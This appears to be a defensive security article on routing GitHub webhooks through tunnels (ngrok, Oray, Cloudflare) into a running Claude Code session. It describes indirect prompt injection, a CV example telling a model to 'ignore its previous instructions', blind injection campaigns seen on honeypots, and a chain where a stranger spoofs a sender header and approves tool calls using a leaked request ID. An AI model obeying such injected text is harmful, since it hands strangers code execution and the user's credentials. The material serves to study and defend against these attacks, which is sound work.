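# Receiving webhooks on a local AI agent through a public tunnel: attack surface and mitigations

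## How an outside event reaches an agent on a private computer

A webhook is an HTTP request that an online service sends to a previously registered address when some event occurs. HTTP is the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Usually a person's computer sends the request and a server responds, but with a webhook the service sends the request. According to GitHub's *About webhooks*, a user of the code-hosting site provides a web address and chooses which kinds of event to receive, and GitHub then sends a request with data about each event as it happens. The alternative is polling, where a program repeatedly checks the service for changes.

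Many webhooks go to a server that does one fixed thing, such as starting a test run or posting a message in a chat room. A newer use is to send them to an AI agent, a program in which a language model works through a task in steps and calls tools that read files or run commands. An agent session is a running conversation between the model and a machine, with its accumulated context, tools and permissions. If the session runs on a private computer, webhooks commonly reach it through a tunnel, a connection that the private computer opens to a public server, which then forwards public requests back through it. The tunnel is convenient, but it may also let strangers send text to a program that can run commands.

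The running example is a developer who keeps a project on GitHub, which builds and tests the code after each change. The developer is halfway through tracking down a bug with a coding agent on their laptop when a build fails. They want the failure message to reach the agent immediately, without anyone copying it over, so that the agent can start looking for the cause.

### From GitHub to the laptop

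The provider, the outside service that sends the webhook, is GitHub in this example, and it calls the event `workflow_run`. According to *Webhook events and payloads*, GitHub sends the "completed" form of this event whether the run succeeded or failed, so the receiving program has to check the data for the outcome. The request has a body of structured text, of up to 25 MB, and a set of headers, the labelled lines that precede the body. The headers give the event's name and a unique identifier for the delivery. If the developer has set a secret for the webhook, they also include a signature that lets the laptop check that GitHub sent the body and that nobody altered it.

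The laptop normally has no address to which GitHub could send any of this. In many homes and small offices all the devices share one public internet address. The router manages the sharing through network address translation (NAT), which makes the whole household look like a single machine from outside. Srisuresh (2008), in *State of P2P Communication across NATs*, draws the consequence: devices behind such a router normally have no permanently visible public ports at which an incoming connection could aim. (A port is a number that tells a computer which of its programs a connection is for.)

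IPv6, the newer addressing scheme, has enough addresses for every device, which in principle would make the laptop reachable again. However, Woodyatt (2011), in *Recommended Simple Security Capabilities in Customer Premises Equipment*, advised router makers to keep blocking unsolicited incoming traffic. Under these recommendations, a router creates a record when a device inside the network sends the first packet of a new exchange to an outside address. The router lets in returning packets that match the record and discards or rejects other incoming traffic, unless its administrator has configured an exception. The document is informational, so router makers don't have to follow it, but its recommendations follow what users already expected from NAT.

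Some developers set up such an exception, but this requires control of the router, which a guest on café Wi-Fi or an employee on an office network rarely has. It also works badly where the public address keeps changing.

An outward connection avoids the problem because the laptop starts it, so the router lets the replies in. Once the router has recorded the connection, data can travel both ways for as long as it stays open. *Port Forwarding Services Are Forwarding Security Risks* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes how commercial tunnel services use such connections. The user installs a small program, the tunnel client, inside the private network. The client opens one or more lasting connections to the service's public server, and the service assigns a domain name that leads to that server. When someone sends a request to that domain, the server forwards it over an open connection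 to the client, which passes it to a program on the local network. Replies go back the same way.

One of the most widely used tunnel services is ngrok. Its client connects outward on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, so the firewall needs no new rule. Cloudflare runs a similar service whose client keeps four long-lived connections to two data centres, in case one fails.

Setting up a tunnel for GitHub webhooks takes a few minutes. In ngrok's guide, *GitHub Repository Webhooks*, the user starts a program on local port 3000, runs `ngrok http 3000`, and pastes the resulting public address into the repository's webhook settings. GitHub's requests then arrive on the laptop. Verifying that they come from GitHub is a separate step near the end of the guide, and the tunnel works without it.

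Cloudflare advertises its tunnel with the words "No attack surface". That is fair about open ports on the router, but not about the program receiving the traffic, which still has to read whatever the tunnel delivers. ngrok is more candid, saying that the machine accepts no inbound connections but that the tunnel's address is public as soon as it exists and anyone who has it can open it.

### From the local port to a command

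The tunnel client delivers the request to a port on the laptop's loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to connect to itself. The receiver, a local program, listens on that port, accepts the webhook and decides whether to pass it to the agent. If the receiver listens only on the loopback address, other machines can't connect to it directly. A tunnel makes this protection much weaker, because the tunnel client runs on the same laptop and its connections count as local.

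Anthropic's *Channels reference* contains a small receiver of this kind for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It listens on port 8788 and forwards the body of every POST request (an HTTP request that carries data) to the open session. The test message in the walkthrough is a build failure notice with the words "build failed on main" and a link to the run. The model receives this text inside a tag that names its source, then responds by reading files, running commands or doing whatever else the message seems to call for.

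At that point the webhook has led to a tool call. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a shell command that reruns the failing test, and the agent software runs it on the laptop, in some cases after asking the developer. GitHub waits up to ten seconds for a reply, and the example receiver returns "ok" as soon as it has passed the text on, so GitHub gets no information about the tool call.

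### Why text can act as an instruction

Prompt injection is text written to make an agent that reads it act against its user's wishes. Often the attacker has no access to the agent and leaves the text where the agent will come across it, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

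The weakness comes from how agents feed text to models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model reasons about the state of the task, picks a tool, gets the result and repeats until it has finished. The software joins the whole conversation, including the system's standing instructions, the developer's request and the output of every tool, into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Short markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate, so a sentence in a build log is processed through the same mechanism as a sentence the developer typed.

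David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. The same fix doesn't work for a language model, which only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never go away entirely, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged system that a less privileged party can trick into misusing its privileges.

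*RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents more robust to injection, shows why training a model to ignore every instruction in data would break the agent. Tool results often contain instructions that the agent should follow, such as a web page's request to enter a code sent by email. Build logs contain many such instructions. An error message with instructions to install a missing package is useful, and a good agent follows them. A malicious line naming a different package would look much the same.

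Partial defences exist. Some developers train models to give more weight to trusted instructions, and some mark untrusted text with special tokens. Others process outside data in a separate context that cannot alter the agent's instructions, which works but makes it harder for the agent to combine information from several sources. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the published studies show a partial reduction in risk but no general solution. The tag around Claude Code's incoming events is also a marker. It can help the model identify where a message came from, but a hostile sentence inside the tag is still in the model's context.

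### What a session holds that a test server does not

Developers have tunnelled webhooks to their laptops for years, mostly to test code before deploying it. The sample program in GitHub's *Handling webhook deliveries* is typical. It reads the event's name from a header, picks out a field or two from the body, and prints a line such as the title of a newly opened issue. If a stranger writes something hostile in the title, the program only prints it, because the text can't add to the actions the programmer chose in advance.

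An agent session has no such short list. According to Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels*, the feature is useful because an event arrives where the agent already has the developer's files open and remembers what the two were debugging. The agent works on real files on the developer's own machine. Anthropic also offers sessions that start fresh in a cloud sandbox, where far less is at risk at the start. The developer's machine probably also holds credentials, such as keys for the code host, tokens for cloud accounts, and perhaps passwords in a configuration file. An agent that can run shell commands can often read and use them.

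*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats this as the point where injection goes from producing misleading content to leaking data and making unauthorised changes. David C measures the possible damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For a coding agent with an unrestricted shell, that is close to what a stranger could do at the computer's keyboard.

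Approval prompts can limit what an outside event causes the agent to do. Claude Code pauses when a tool needs permission and waits for the developer to answer. But webhooks are appealing because the agent can react while nobody is at the desk, and an option for unattended use skips most of the prompts. Anthropic advises using that option only in environments the user trusts.

### Four questions to keep apart

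People who ask whether a webhook set-up is "secure" usually have several things in mind at once. It helps to separate them:

- Who can reach the port?
- Who sent this request?
- Who wrote the text inside it?
- What may the agent do after reading it?

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes what can reach an agent from how far a missed instruction can spread once it gets there. For webhooks, it is also useful to distinguish who delivers a message from who wrote it, because they are often different parties.

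Restricting the tunnel to GitHub's network addresses blocks strangers who scan the web for open addresses, but it doesn't tell the developer whose webhook has arrived. Anyone with a GitHub account can create a repository, add a webhook to it, and enter the developer's tunnel address as the destination. GitHub will send that request from its own machines, so the tunnel will accept it.

A signature check shows that the request came from a party holding the secret for this webhook and that the body is intact. However, an outside contributor can propose a change that includes a failing test, and the test can print a line telling the reader to download and run a script. When the build fails, GitHub sends an accurate, correctly signed notice, and the agent follows the link to the log and reads the line. This can happen without any malfunction in GitHub or the tunnel, because the signature covers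 only the delivery of the notice and gives no assurance about the people who wrote the text it contains or links to.

The data includes a field called `sender`, which identifies the user who triggered the event, but GitHub warns against relying on it. If GitHub cannot identify that user, it fills in a placeholder account named "ghost". Even a correct name may not show who wrote the code, since a trusted colleague can restart the tests on an outsider's branch.

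If the developer knows that a trusted colleague wrote every word, the hostile line in the log is no longer a concern, but someone else may have delivered those words, for instance by capturing an old notice and resending it. An agent can also do damage by acting on a well-meant message. If a colleague remarks that the old build folders need clearing out, an agent with unrestricted shell access could delete the wrong ones.

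The remaining question is what the agent should be allowed to do. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly to the failed build, the rule would leave the agent able to do almost nothing, because an outside contributor has no right to read the developer's files or run commands on the laptop. A workable arrangement is probably less strict, letting the agent read the project and propose a fix but requiring it to ask before it runs anything. Even this arrangement depends on the answers to the other three questions. If anyone can post "build failed on main" to the port, a stranger can make the agent investigate a fault that does not exist, and its mistaken report then goes to a developer who has every permission the agent lacks and may act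 on it.

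## What tunnels expose and who comes looking: ngrok, Oray and decoy AI servers

A stranger who wants to post a false build failure to the developer's laptop first has to learn the tunnel's address. These addresses can be found even though they often contain a string of random characters. Wang and colleagues collected 6,865,169 tunnel names in a little over five months without having to guess any of them.

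### How the names turned up

The study covers ngrok and Oray, a Chinese provider of the same kind of service. The researchers took the tunnel names from two passive DNS databases. DNS translates a name such as `example.com` into a server's numeric address, and passive DNS databases record the names that people's computers look up. A tunnel's name can end up in one of these databases if anyone looks it up through a DNS server that contributes records. A single visit by the developer in a browser or GitHub's first webhook delivery may be enough.

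Between 21 June and 1 December 2022 the team's software tried to open the sites behind these names, and saved a screenshot and the page's files whenever it succeeded. It reached 275,513 sites, or 4% of the names. The share was only 1.6% for ngrok, probably because most ngrok tunnels are short-lived, since 83% of the ngrok sites lasted less than two days. A tunnel that a developer opens for an afternoon may well be gone before anyone tries its name, but one that stays up for weeks so that an agent can react to overnight builds lacks that protection. The researchers acknowledge that the databases also favour busy and long-lived sites, so many brief tunnels are probably missing from them.

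### What the sites gave access to

The team trained a model on 5,513 labelled examples to sort the sites by the text and layout of their pages. It was right about 95% of the time. It put 32.31% of the sites in categories that give access to critical data or infrastructure, such as office systems, code repositories, smart-home controllers and industrial control systems. The sites included the control system of a steel mill and the lighting management of an airport.

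That headline figure looks somewhat too high. The eight sensitive categories in the study's table add up to 26.35%. The total reaches 32.31% only if it includes default pages (5.96%), the placeholders a web server shows before anyone has put a site on it. Oray also accounts for five sixths of the reachable sites, so it dominates the combined figures. For ngrok alone, the eight categories come to about 22%.

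The other widely quoted figure, that 18.57% of the sites had no access control, comes from a sample of sites in sensitive categories that the researchers examined by hand. It can't be applied to the whole collection, although the abstract presents it as a share of all tunnelled sites. The rate varied widely between categories. About 14% of the 118 industrial control systems in the sample required no login, compared with 65% of the data stores. Some of the samples were very small. The study reports that 83% of the remote desktops running noVNC required no login, and the published percentages are consistent with five sites out of six.

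The notebook servers and remote code editors in this 2022 collection are probably the closest thing to a coding agent, because they run whatever code a visitor types. The researchers classed them as code repositories, and every site they examined in that category asked for a username and password. The operators evidently knew that these tools needed a login, or used software that came with one. A home-made webhook receiver has no login page, because GitHub couldn't fill one in, so its author has to add some other check.

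Few ngrok users added an access check at the tunnel. Of the 46,110 ngrok sites the team reached, 7.05% required a password at ngrok's end and 0.12% restricted which network addresses could connect. Many of the rest may have had their own login pages, so these figures don't show how many were open to everyone.

The study's data can't show how many of the tunnels carried webhooks. For safety and ethical reasons, the software visited only each site's landing page, since following links on an unprotected industrial console could have activated a physical device. A webhook receiver that responds only to POST requests on one path would have returned an error or a blank page.

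The team also emailed 230 addresses to warn the owners of sensitive sites, and got one reply, which contained no concrete feedback. Sixty-eight recipients opened a one-minute questionnaire about why the site was online, but none filled it in. It is therefore unclear how many owners knew their systems were public.

### Two flaws in Oray's own protocol

A tunnel adds software and a network path that the developer has to trust. Wang and colleagues found two faults in Oray's tunnel. An attacker positioned between the user's computer and Oray's servers, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, could use either fault to interfere.

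The first fault was in the connection that carries the visitors' requests. Oray used its own variant of HTTP, which attached a code to each message that was supposed to reveal tampering. Such a code normally depends on a secret key, but Oray's depended only on the message's length, so anyone could change the contents and recalculate it. On their own test machines, the researchers altered requests and replies without either end detecting the changes.

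An attacker could therefore rewrite a webhook, such as a build failure notice, after it had left GitHub and passed through Oray's server. A receiver that checks GitHub's signature would reject the altered notice, but the attacker could still read the original.

The second fault was more serious. When the Oray client starts, it asks a control server which local program should receive the traffic. The connection was encrypted, but the client didn't properly verify the server's certificate, which proves its identity, so an attacker could impersonate the server and send different instructions. In the team's tests, the client then forwarded outside traffic to any address and port the researchers chose, including other machines on the private network. An attacker could also trigger the change at will, because the client fetched its instructions again whenever it received invalid data. A signature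 check in the webhook receiver doesn't stop this attack, since the traffic can go to a different program without the check. Oray confirmed the faults and paid the researchers a reward.

The researchers reported no equivalent faults in ngrok, whose client used a single encrypted connection for both traffic and instructions. But anyone could register with ngrok, and criminals did so, whereas Oray asked new customers for photographs of an identity card and a live face scan. The malware-checking service VirusTotal had reports on 142 ngrok server addresses, and at least one detection engine had flagged 76% of them. Legitimate customers share those addresses, so a developer may find that an employer's network blocks ngrok.

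### Why a random name is not a secret

A tunnel's name is harder to keep secret than a password, which only the two parties using it handle. Many parties must handle the name before a webhook can arrive, and it may remain in DNS records, among other places.

Another is the public log of certificates. A site needs a certificate for browsers to open an encrypted connection to it without a warning, and the authorities that issue certificates publish them in logs that anyone can search. The logs exist to expose certificates issued by mistake or fraud, but scanning programs also watch them for new hostnames as they appear. A tunnel's hostname stays out of the logs if its provider uses a wildcard certificate, which covers every name under a domain, because the log then shows only an asterisk in place of the random part. According to Wang and colleagues, ngrok issued separate certificates for its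 sites at the time of the study and Oray did not.

People also pass the name on. GitHub shows a webhook's address to everyone who administers the repository, and an account with the tunnel provider usually lists it too. Developers paste it into chat messages, bug reports and configuration files that later become public. Some advertise it in public directories, which list thousands of servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard commonly used to give agents new tools by letting them call programs on outside servers. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company OX examined 15,465 listed MCP servers and found some that ran through consumer tunnels.

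In 2022 ngrok also put the public IP address of the user's network into the names of free tunnels, as in `f4e5-103-90-249-114.ngrok.io`, where everything after the first hyphen is the address. The team found 261,765 such names, which revealed 63,264 distinct IPv4 addresses and 20,234 IPv6 addresses in 173 countries. In the published examples the random part is four hexadecimal digits long, which allows 65,536 combinations, so an attacker who already knew a company's network address could in principle have tried them all. A stranger who came across a name could also get a rough idea of where the computer was and which internet provider it used.

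The services that developers are likely to choose today differ in how much they give away:

- **Cloudflare's quick tunnels** need no account. Each start of the client produces a new name made of random words under `trycloudflare.com`, and a wildcard certificate covers them all, so the certificate logs don't contain the name. DNS records and pasted links still can.
- **ngrok** moved its tunnels to new domains in 2023 and now gives each free account a fixed name. This is convenient, because the developer doesn't have to change the webhook settings after every restart, but a name that leaks once stays useful to whoever has it.
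- **Tailscale Funnel** publishes a program from a private network that Tailscale manages for the user. The public name consists of the computer's name and the network's name. The computer gets its own certificate, so the full name goes into the public logs whether or not anyone ever visits it.

A developer who isn't sure whether a tunnel's hostname is public can open the tunnel in a browser and look at the certificate. If the certificate gives the full hostname, it is already public.

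A long random path at the end of the address is better protected, because it doesn't appear in DNS or certificates. But it still appears in the webhook settings, log files, and every copy of the link.

### Who can read the traffic

When a tunnel address starts with `https`, traffic is encrypted between the sender and the machine that holds the certificate's private key. With ngrok's ordinary web tunnels and with Cloudflare's, that machine belongs to the provider, which decrypts each request before sending it through the separately encrypted tunnel. The provider can therefore read everything in the request. A build failure notice might contain only a link, but an error report might include customers' details or a password that a program printed by accident. On the laptop, the client usually passes the request to the local port without encryption, which is harmless in most cases because the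 data never leaves the computer.

Tailscale Funnel, by contrast, decrypts traffic on the user's own computer. Tailscale's public server reads the requested hostname, which is visible at the start of an encrypted connection, and passes the rest through without decrypting it. ngrok also has a type of tunnel that leaves decryption to the user, but `ngrok http 3000` doesn't create one.

The difference matters more for confidentiality than for forgery. A receiver that checks GitHub's signature will detect any change the tunnel provider makes to the body. If the receiver checks nothing, the developer has to trust the provider to deliver the body unchanged, and also has to trust everyone who might learn the address.

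### What else answers on the same port

The developer gives GitHub an address ending in, say, `/webhook`, but the tunnel forwards every path on the port unless configured otherwise. A stranger can request the front page, an administration page or a settings file, and whatever program listens on the port will respond. The risk is greater when the webhook path is a minor feature of a larger program than when the program is a small receiver with nothing else to find.

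OpenClaw, a program of this larger kind, is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's machine, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can run commands. It was first called Clawdbot, then briefly Moltbot, and the older names still appear in reports. Its central program, the gateway, listens on port 18789. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the gateway gave access on that port to its configuration, the full history of the user's conversations with the assistant, the paired devices and the connected messaging channels. The configuration contained, in plain text, the user's keys for AI providers, the gateway's password, and the credentials for Telegram, Discord and Slack.

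Forwarding port 18789 to receive webhooks therefore exposes all of this too, with only the gateway's own login to protect it. Until late January 2026, OpenClaw required no login by default and could mistake visitors who came through a proxy for local ones.

### What attackers did to decoy servers

Security companies run decoy servers, or honeypots, which imitate a vulnerable program and record what visitors try. Several now imitate AI systems, and attackers find these quickly. Fogel and Cohen of Pillar Security set up an imitation OpenClaw gateway and received the first probes within minutes. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoys across several cloud providers and regions that came under attack almost immediately. In some cases attackers used a newly published flaw within a day.

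The visitors to the OpenClaw decoy seem to have followed a set sequence. They first confirmed that the gateway was real, then requested lists of its agents, sessions and connected machines, and finally requested the configuration and conversation history. Some tried prompt injection. The more capable ones bypassed the language model and sent their requests straight to the gateway's API, which is a faster and more reliable way to get passwords than persuading a model to reveal them.

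Fogel and Cohen conclude that the attackers had read the source code because every method they probed exists in it, but this is true only of the methods in the report's main list. The report also includes generic probes such as `ping` and `echo`, and attempts to run commands through a method that OpenClaw's gateway never had, which Fogel and Cohen think were aimed at a different product. The traffic looks like a mixture of well-informed attacks and general-purpose scanning. All of it came from seven addresses, with 67% from just one. The report is good evidence that someone was working through exposed gateways methodically in January 2026, but weaker evidence of how many people were doing so.

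*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, contains the most relevant finding for a webhook receiver that passes text to an agent. It reports attacks on LangChain, Flowise, OpenWebUI and Node-RED, which are used to build or use agents and automated workflows. Wiz calls the technique blind prompt injection because the attacker apparently couldn't see the model's reply. The attacker sends text telling the agent to use its shell tool to contact a domain name that contains a code identifying the target. If the agent obeys, its computer looks up the name, and the lookup reaches a DNS server that the attacker monitors, so the attacker learns which agent runs commands for strangers. In the successful cases, the next command fetched a program from the text-sharing site Pastebin, and the session ended with software mining cryptocurrency at the victim's expense.

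The technique suits webhooks because the attacker doesn't need a reply, and the laptop in the running example returns only the word "ok" to whoever posts to it. The attacker can send the same message to thousands of addresses without knowing what is behind any of them, then wait for lookups.

Wiz says in its report that it saw the commands that ran on its decoys but didn't capture the prompts, and that it reconstructed a likely prompt from published examples of similar attacks. Prompt injection is a plausible explanation, but some of these programs have also had ordinary flaws that let outsiders run commands, and the commands alone don't always show which route the attacker took. The report therefore doesn't measure how often models obey injected prompts.

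Other attacks in the same 90 days did not need a model. Attackers used two weaknesses in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to different AI providers and holds the keys for each of them. It accepted any access token, even the single letter "x", and its page for testing new MCP servers ran whatever command the visitor entered. On a different decoy, an attacker hid a mining program in a folder called `.claude`. Claude Code uses that name for its own settings folder, so an administrator would be less likely to question it, especially on a developer's machine with Claude Code installed.

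Between May and July 2026, about 1,000 sources reached a decoy MCP server that required no login, according to a summary by OffSeq, a security platform that collects threat reports. Of these, 596 used the MCP protocol correctly and 24 went on to exploit the server. The 24 ran 628 shell commands, read 255 files and tried 248 times to look up stored secrets. Three of the credentials they took were later used against a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models at the owner's cost.

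So about one visitor in forty did harm, and the rest looked and left. The low ratio is little reassurance to a developer, since one successful visitor is enough. Tool calls on the decoy also rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. GreyNoise, which monitors scanning across the internet, had run MCP decoys earlier and recorded no attacks aimed at them. The two results suggest that interest in MCP servers grew, although a few very active attackers could account for much of the rise on a single decoy. The SANS Internet Storm Center, another monitoring group, has since described scanners that send MCP's opening message to servers across the internet and also search for the configuration files and credentials of AI assistants.

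None of these reports describes a decoy behind a tunnel. Zenity Labs placed its decoys with cloud providers, where a server usually has its own public address that a scanner can find by trying every possible address. The OpenClaw decoy was therefore probed within minutes, but a new tunnel might not be found as quickly. The decoys are better evidence of what attackers do once they find a tunnel, because an attacker who has its name can send it the same requests.

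### How many OpenClaw installations are exposed

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw installations range from under a thousand to half a million, probably in large part because people counted different things at different times.

A security alert from HKU Information Technology Services, *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, reports more than 900 installations that required no login. The alert uses the project's first name, Clawdbot, so the count probably dates from before the project was renamed Moltbot on 27 January 2026.

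The best-documented large count is from Censys, a company that scans the internet and sells access to the results. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026 and includes the query used to find them, which looks for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". This query would have missed installations whose page already had the OpenClaw title and included decoys that copied one of the old titles. Most of these installations still required a token before a visitor could do anything, so the 21,639 is a count of gateways that anyone could find, while the 900 covers only gateways with no authentication.

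Totals of 135,000 and 500,000 also circulate. They could be compatible with the Censys figure if they are later, because the project was growing very fast. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars on GitHub in four days at the end of January and had more than 360,000 by late April, though a star is a user's bookmark and many people who star a project never install it. A total can also grow because of how it is counted. A list of every address at which OpenClaw has ever appeared keeps getting longer even if the number running on any one day is falling, and an installation that moves between cloud addresses may be counted several times. Without a date and a query, the larger totals can't be compared with 21,639 and shouldn't be used to show a trend.

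All of these numbers are weak evidence about tunnels. An internet scan tries a port, such as 18789, on one IP address after another. A laptop behind a home router doesn't respond, because the router discards the attempt. The tunnel's public end does respond, but it is the provider's server, which thousands of customers share. Wang and colleagues found 2.8 million ngrok names on only 189 IP addresses. The provider's server uses the name in each request to choose which laptop receives it, so a scanner that knows only the IP address gets an error page and can't see any of the tunnels behind that address.

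Censys' results fit this explanation. At least 30% of the installations it identified were on Alibaba's cloud, where servers commonly have public addresses. But its query also covered pages that Censys indexes by name, so a tunnel could appear if its name had already leaked, for instance through a certificate log. Censys notes that many users reportedly reach OpenClaw through Cloudflare's tunnels and that nobody has published reliable figures for them. The largest collection of tunnel names is still the one from 2022, which ended almost three years before OpenClaw's first release.

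## A webhook receiver for a running Claude Code session

What a stranger can do with a tunnel's name depends on the program listening behind it. In the running example, that program is `webhook.ts`, a short file the developer copied from Anthropic's documentation. It uses channels, a Claude Code feature that lets a local program push messages into an open session.

Channels are still a research preview and need Claude Code 2.1.80 or later. The newest version listed in Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2026) on 3 December 2026 was 2.1.335. Anthropic warns that the command-line flags and message format may change, and for now it leaves the flags out of the program's help text. Channels aren't available to people who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

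### From the port into the conversation

A channel is an MCP server that can also send the agent messages unprompted. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts the receiver as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the streams that connect a program to whatever started it. Other machines can't write to those streams, so they can only reach the receiver through the small web server it runs on 127.0.0.1:8788.

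When the receiver connects, it declares a capability named `claude/channel`, and Claude Code starts listening for its notifications. The receiver also supplies a short instruction for the model. In Anthropic's example, the instruction is that events are one-way and the model should "read them and act". A developer who expects text from outsiders could write a more cautious instruction, though the model might not always follow it.

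For each request, the receiver copies the body into a notification and adds the request's path and method. Claude Code puts the body inside a `channel` tag, with the path and method as attributes. A third attribute, `source`, contains the receiver's configured name, which the caller can't change. The developer sees only a one-line summary in the terminal, such as `← webhook: build failed on main`, followed by whatever the agent does about it.

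The receiver's code checks neither the method nor the path of a request, although Anthropic describes it as forwarding POST requests. Opening the address in a browser sends a GET request, which also creates an event. The event's body is empty, but the path, which the visitor chose, still reaches the model.

Events queue, and Claude handles them in order. If several arrive while it is busy, it gets them all on its next turn and treats them as a group, which is convenient when one bad commit breaks six builds. But the group can also include a stranger's message alongside a genuine notice from GitHub, in tags with the same `source`, because both came through the same receiver.

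Claude Code never acknowledges an event, so the receiver can confirm only that it wrote the notification to the stream. If the developer forgot to enable the channel for the session, or the organisation's policy blocks it, Claude Code discards the event without an error, and GitHub still gets an "ok". A developer who needs confirmation has to make the receiver track events and give the model a tool for reporting back on them.

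### Pointing a tunnel at port 8788

In the example code, a comment beside the address setting reads "localhost-only: nothing outside this machine can POST". That is true in the walkthrough, which tests the receiver with a command typed on the same computer and doesn't explain how GitHub would reach it. Once the developer runs `ngrok http 8788` to let GitHub reach the receiver, the comment is no longer true, because requests from the tunnel count as local.

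The minimal receiver has no other check, so anyone with the address can write to the agent. Anthropic acknowledges on the same page that "an ungated channel is a prompt injection vector" and advises developers to check each sender against an allowlist before passing anything on. In a group chat, the receiver should check the sender's ID, not the group's, or everyone in an approved group could write to the session.

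Anthropic's Telegram and Discord plugins build their lists by pairing. The user sends the bot a message and gets a code back. When the user approves that code in the Claude Code session, the plugin adds their account to the list. This works because Telegram and Discord have already logged the person in, so the account ID is good evidence of who sent the message. The plugins fetch messages from the platform, so they need no public address.

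A webhook receiver has no logged-in account to check. The closest equivalent is GitHub's signature.

### Why the longer example is riskier

Anthropic's page also has a longer version of `webhook.ts`, which adds replies, a sender check and remote approval of tool calls. Behind a tunnel, this version is more dangerous than the shorter one, though a developer might choose it as the safer receiver because of the sender check.

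The check accepts only requests whose `X-Sender` header is `dev`. Callers set their own headers and the value is in the public documentation, so anyone can send it. According to a comment in the code, this check is for the local walkthrough, and a real chat bridge would check the platform's user ID. GitHub doesn't send an `X-Sender` header, so the receiver rejects its genuine webhooks. A developer who can't work out why may delete the check.

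The longer version also publishes the agent's outgoing messages at `/events` so the developer can watch them during testing. The code handles this path before checking the sender, so anyone who adds `/events` to the tunnel's address can read the agent's replies and approval prompts as they appear.

With the longer example, unlike the minimal receiver, an attacker could ask what is in a configuration file and read the reply. The attackers in Wiz's report apparently couldn't see replies.

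### Who can answer an approval prompt

An approval prompt in the terminal is little use to a developer who is out at lunch. Version 2.1.81, described in the release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.81*, added a way to relay these prompts to a phone. It works as follows:

1. Claude Code creates a short request ID and sends it to the channel with the tool's name, a description and a preview of the arguments.
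2. The channel forwards the prompt to a chat app.
3. The developer replies with "yes" or "no" and the ID.
4. The channel recognises this pattern and sends the verdict to Claude Code instead of passing the text to the model.

The terminal dialog stays open, and Claude Code uses whichever answer comes first. An approval covers one tool call. The relay doesn't include the dialogs for trusting a project or a new MCP server, which appear only in the terminal.

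The request ID has five letters and never includes "l", which is easy to mistake for a 1 or a capital I on a phone. There are 25^5 = 9,765,625 possible IDs, which is enough to tell prompts apart. In a session with 100 prompts, the chance that any two share an ID is about 0.05%. If an ID repeats, Claude Code ignores remote answers that use it, and the developer must answer at the terminal.

The ID matches an answer to a request, but it doesn't authenticate the person answering. Everyone who sees the prompt also sees the ID. The ID wouldn't be a strong password even if it stayed secret. Claude Code silently drops answers with a wrong ID, and Anthropic's documentation mentions no limit on attempts. At 300 attempts a second, a program could try every ID in about nine hours, and a prompt that opens in the evening may stay open that long.

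In the longer example, a stranger who knows the tunnel's address could open `/events`, then post an instruction with the header `X-Sender: dev`, such as one to download and run a script. If the agent tries to comply and Claude Code asks for permission, the prompt and its ID appear in the stream, so the stranger doesn't have to guess the ID. The stranger posts "yes" and the ID with the same header, the dialog on the laptop closes, and the script runs. Approval prompts are useful because someone other than the attacker makes the decision, but here the attacker can make it.

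The attacker might not need to approve anything. According to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), auto mode became Claude Code's default that week. In this mode, a classifier decides on tool calls that would otherwise go to the developer, and no dialog opens for the calls it allows.

A proper sender check blocks strangers, but the developer still has to choose carefully whom to allow. Anyone who can reply through a channel with relay can also approve or deny tool calls, because the same allowlist covers both. For example, a colleague added only to ask about the build can also approve shell commands on the developer's laptop.

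An authorized user can still approve the wrong command if the approval prompt is misleading. The example code sends the tool's name and description to the phone but leaves out the arguments. For a shell command, the description is usually the model's own summary. If hostile text has misled the model, that summary may be misleading too, so showing the command itself is safer.

Until July 2026 this was only a partial remedy, because Claude Code cut the preview off after 200 characters, so a harmful ending could go unseen. Version 2.1.211 relays arguments of up to 3,500 characters in full and shows the beginning and end of longer ones. It also neutralises invisible characters and characters that reverse text direction. According to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211* (2026), the release fixed a vulnerability that let someone fake the appearance of approval messages.

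Prompts can also leak secrets to the chat platform. From version 2.1.234, Claude Code masks credentials it recognises, such as API keys, before relaying a prompt. It doesn't mask private-key blocks or passwords without a recognisable prefix.

### A receiver suitable for a tunnel

To get build failures to the agent, the developer needs one path that accepts signed POST requests. The web server in `webhook.ts` could handle requests like this:

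```ts
async fetch(req) {
  const url = new URL(req.url)
  if (req.method !== 'POST' || url.pathname !== '/webhook')
    return new Response('not found', { status: 404 })

  const body = await req.text()
  if (!validSignature(body, req.headers))
    return new Response('forbidden', { status: 403 })

  await mcp.notification({ /* as in the minimal example */ })
  return new Response('ok')
}
```

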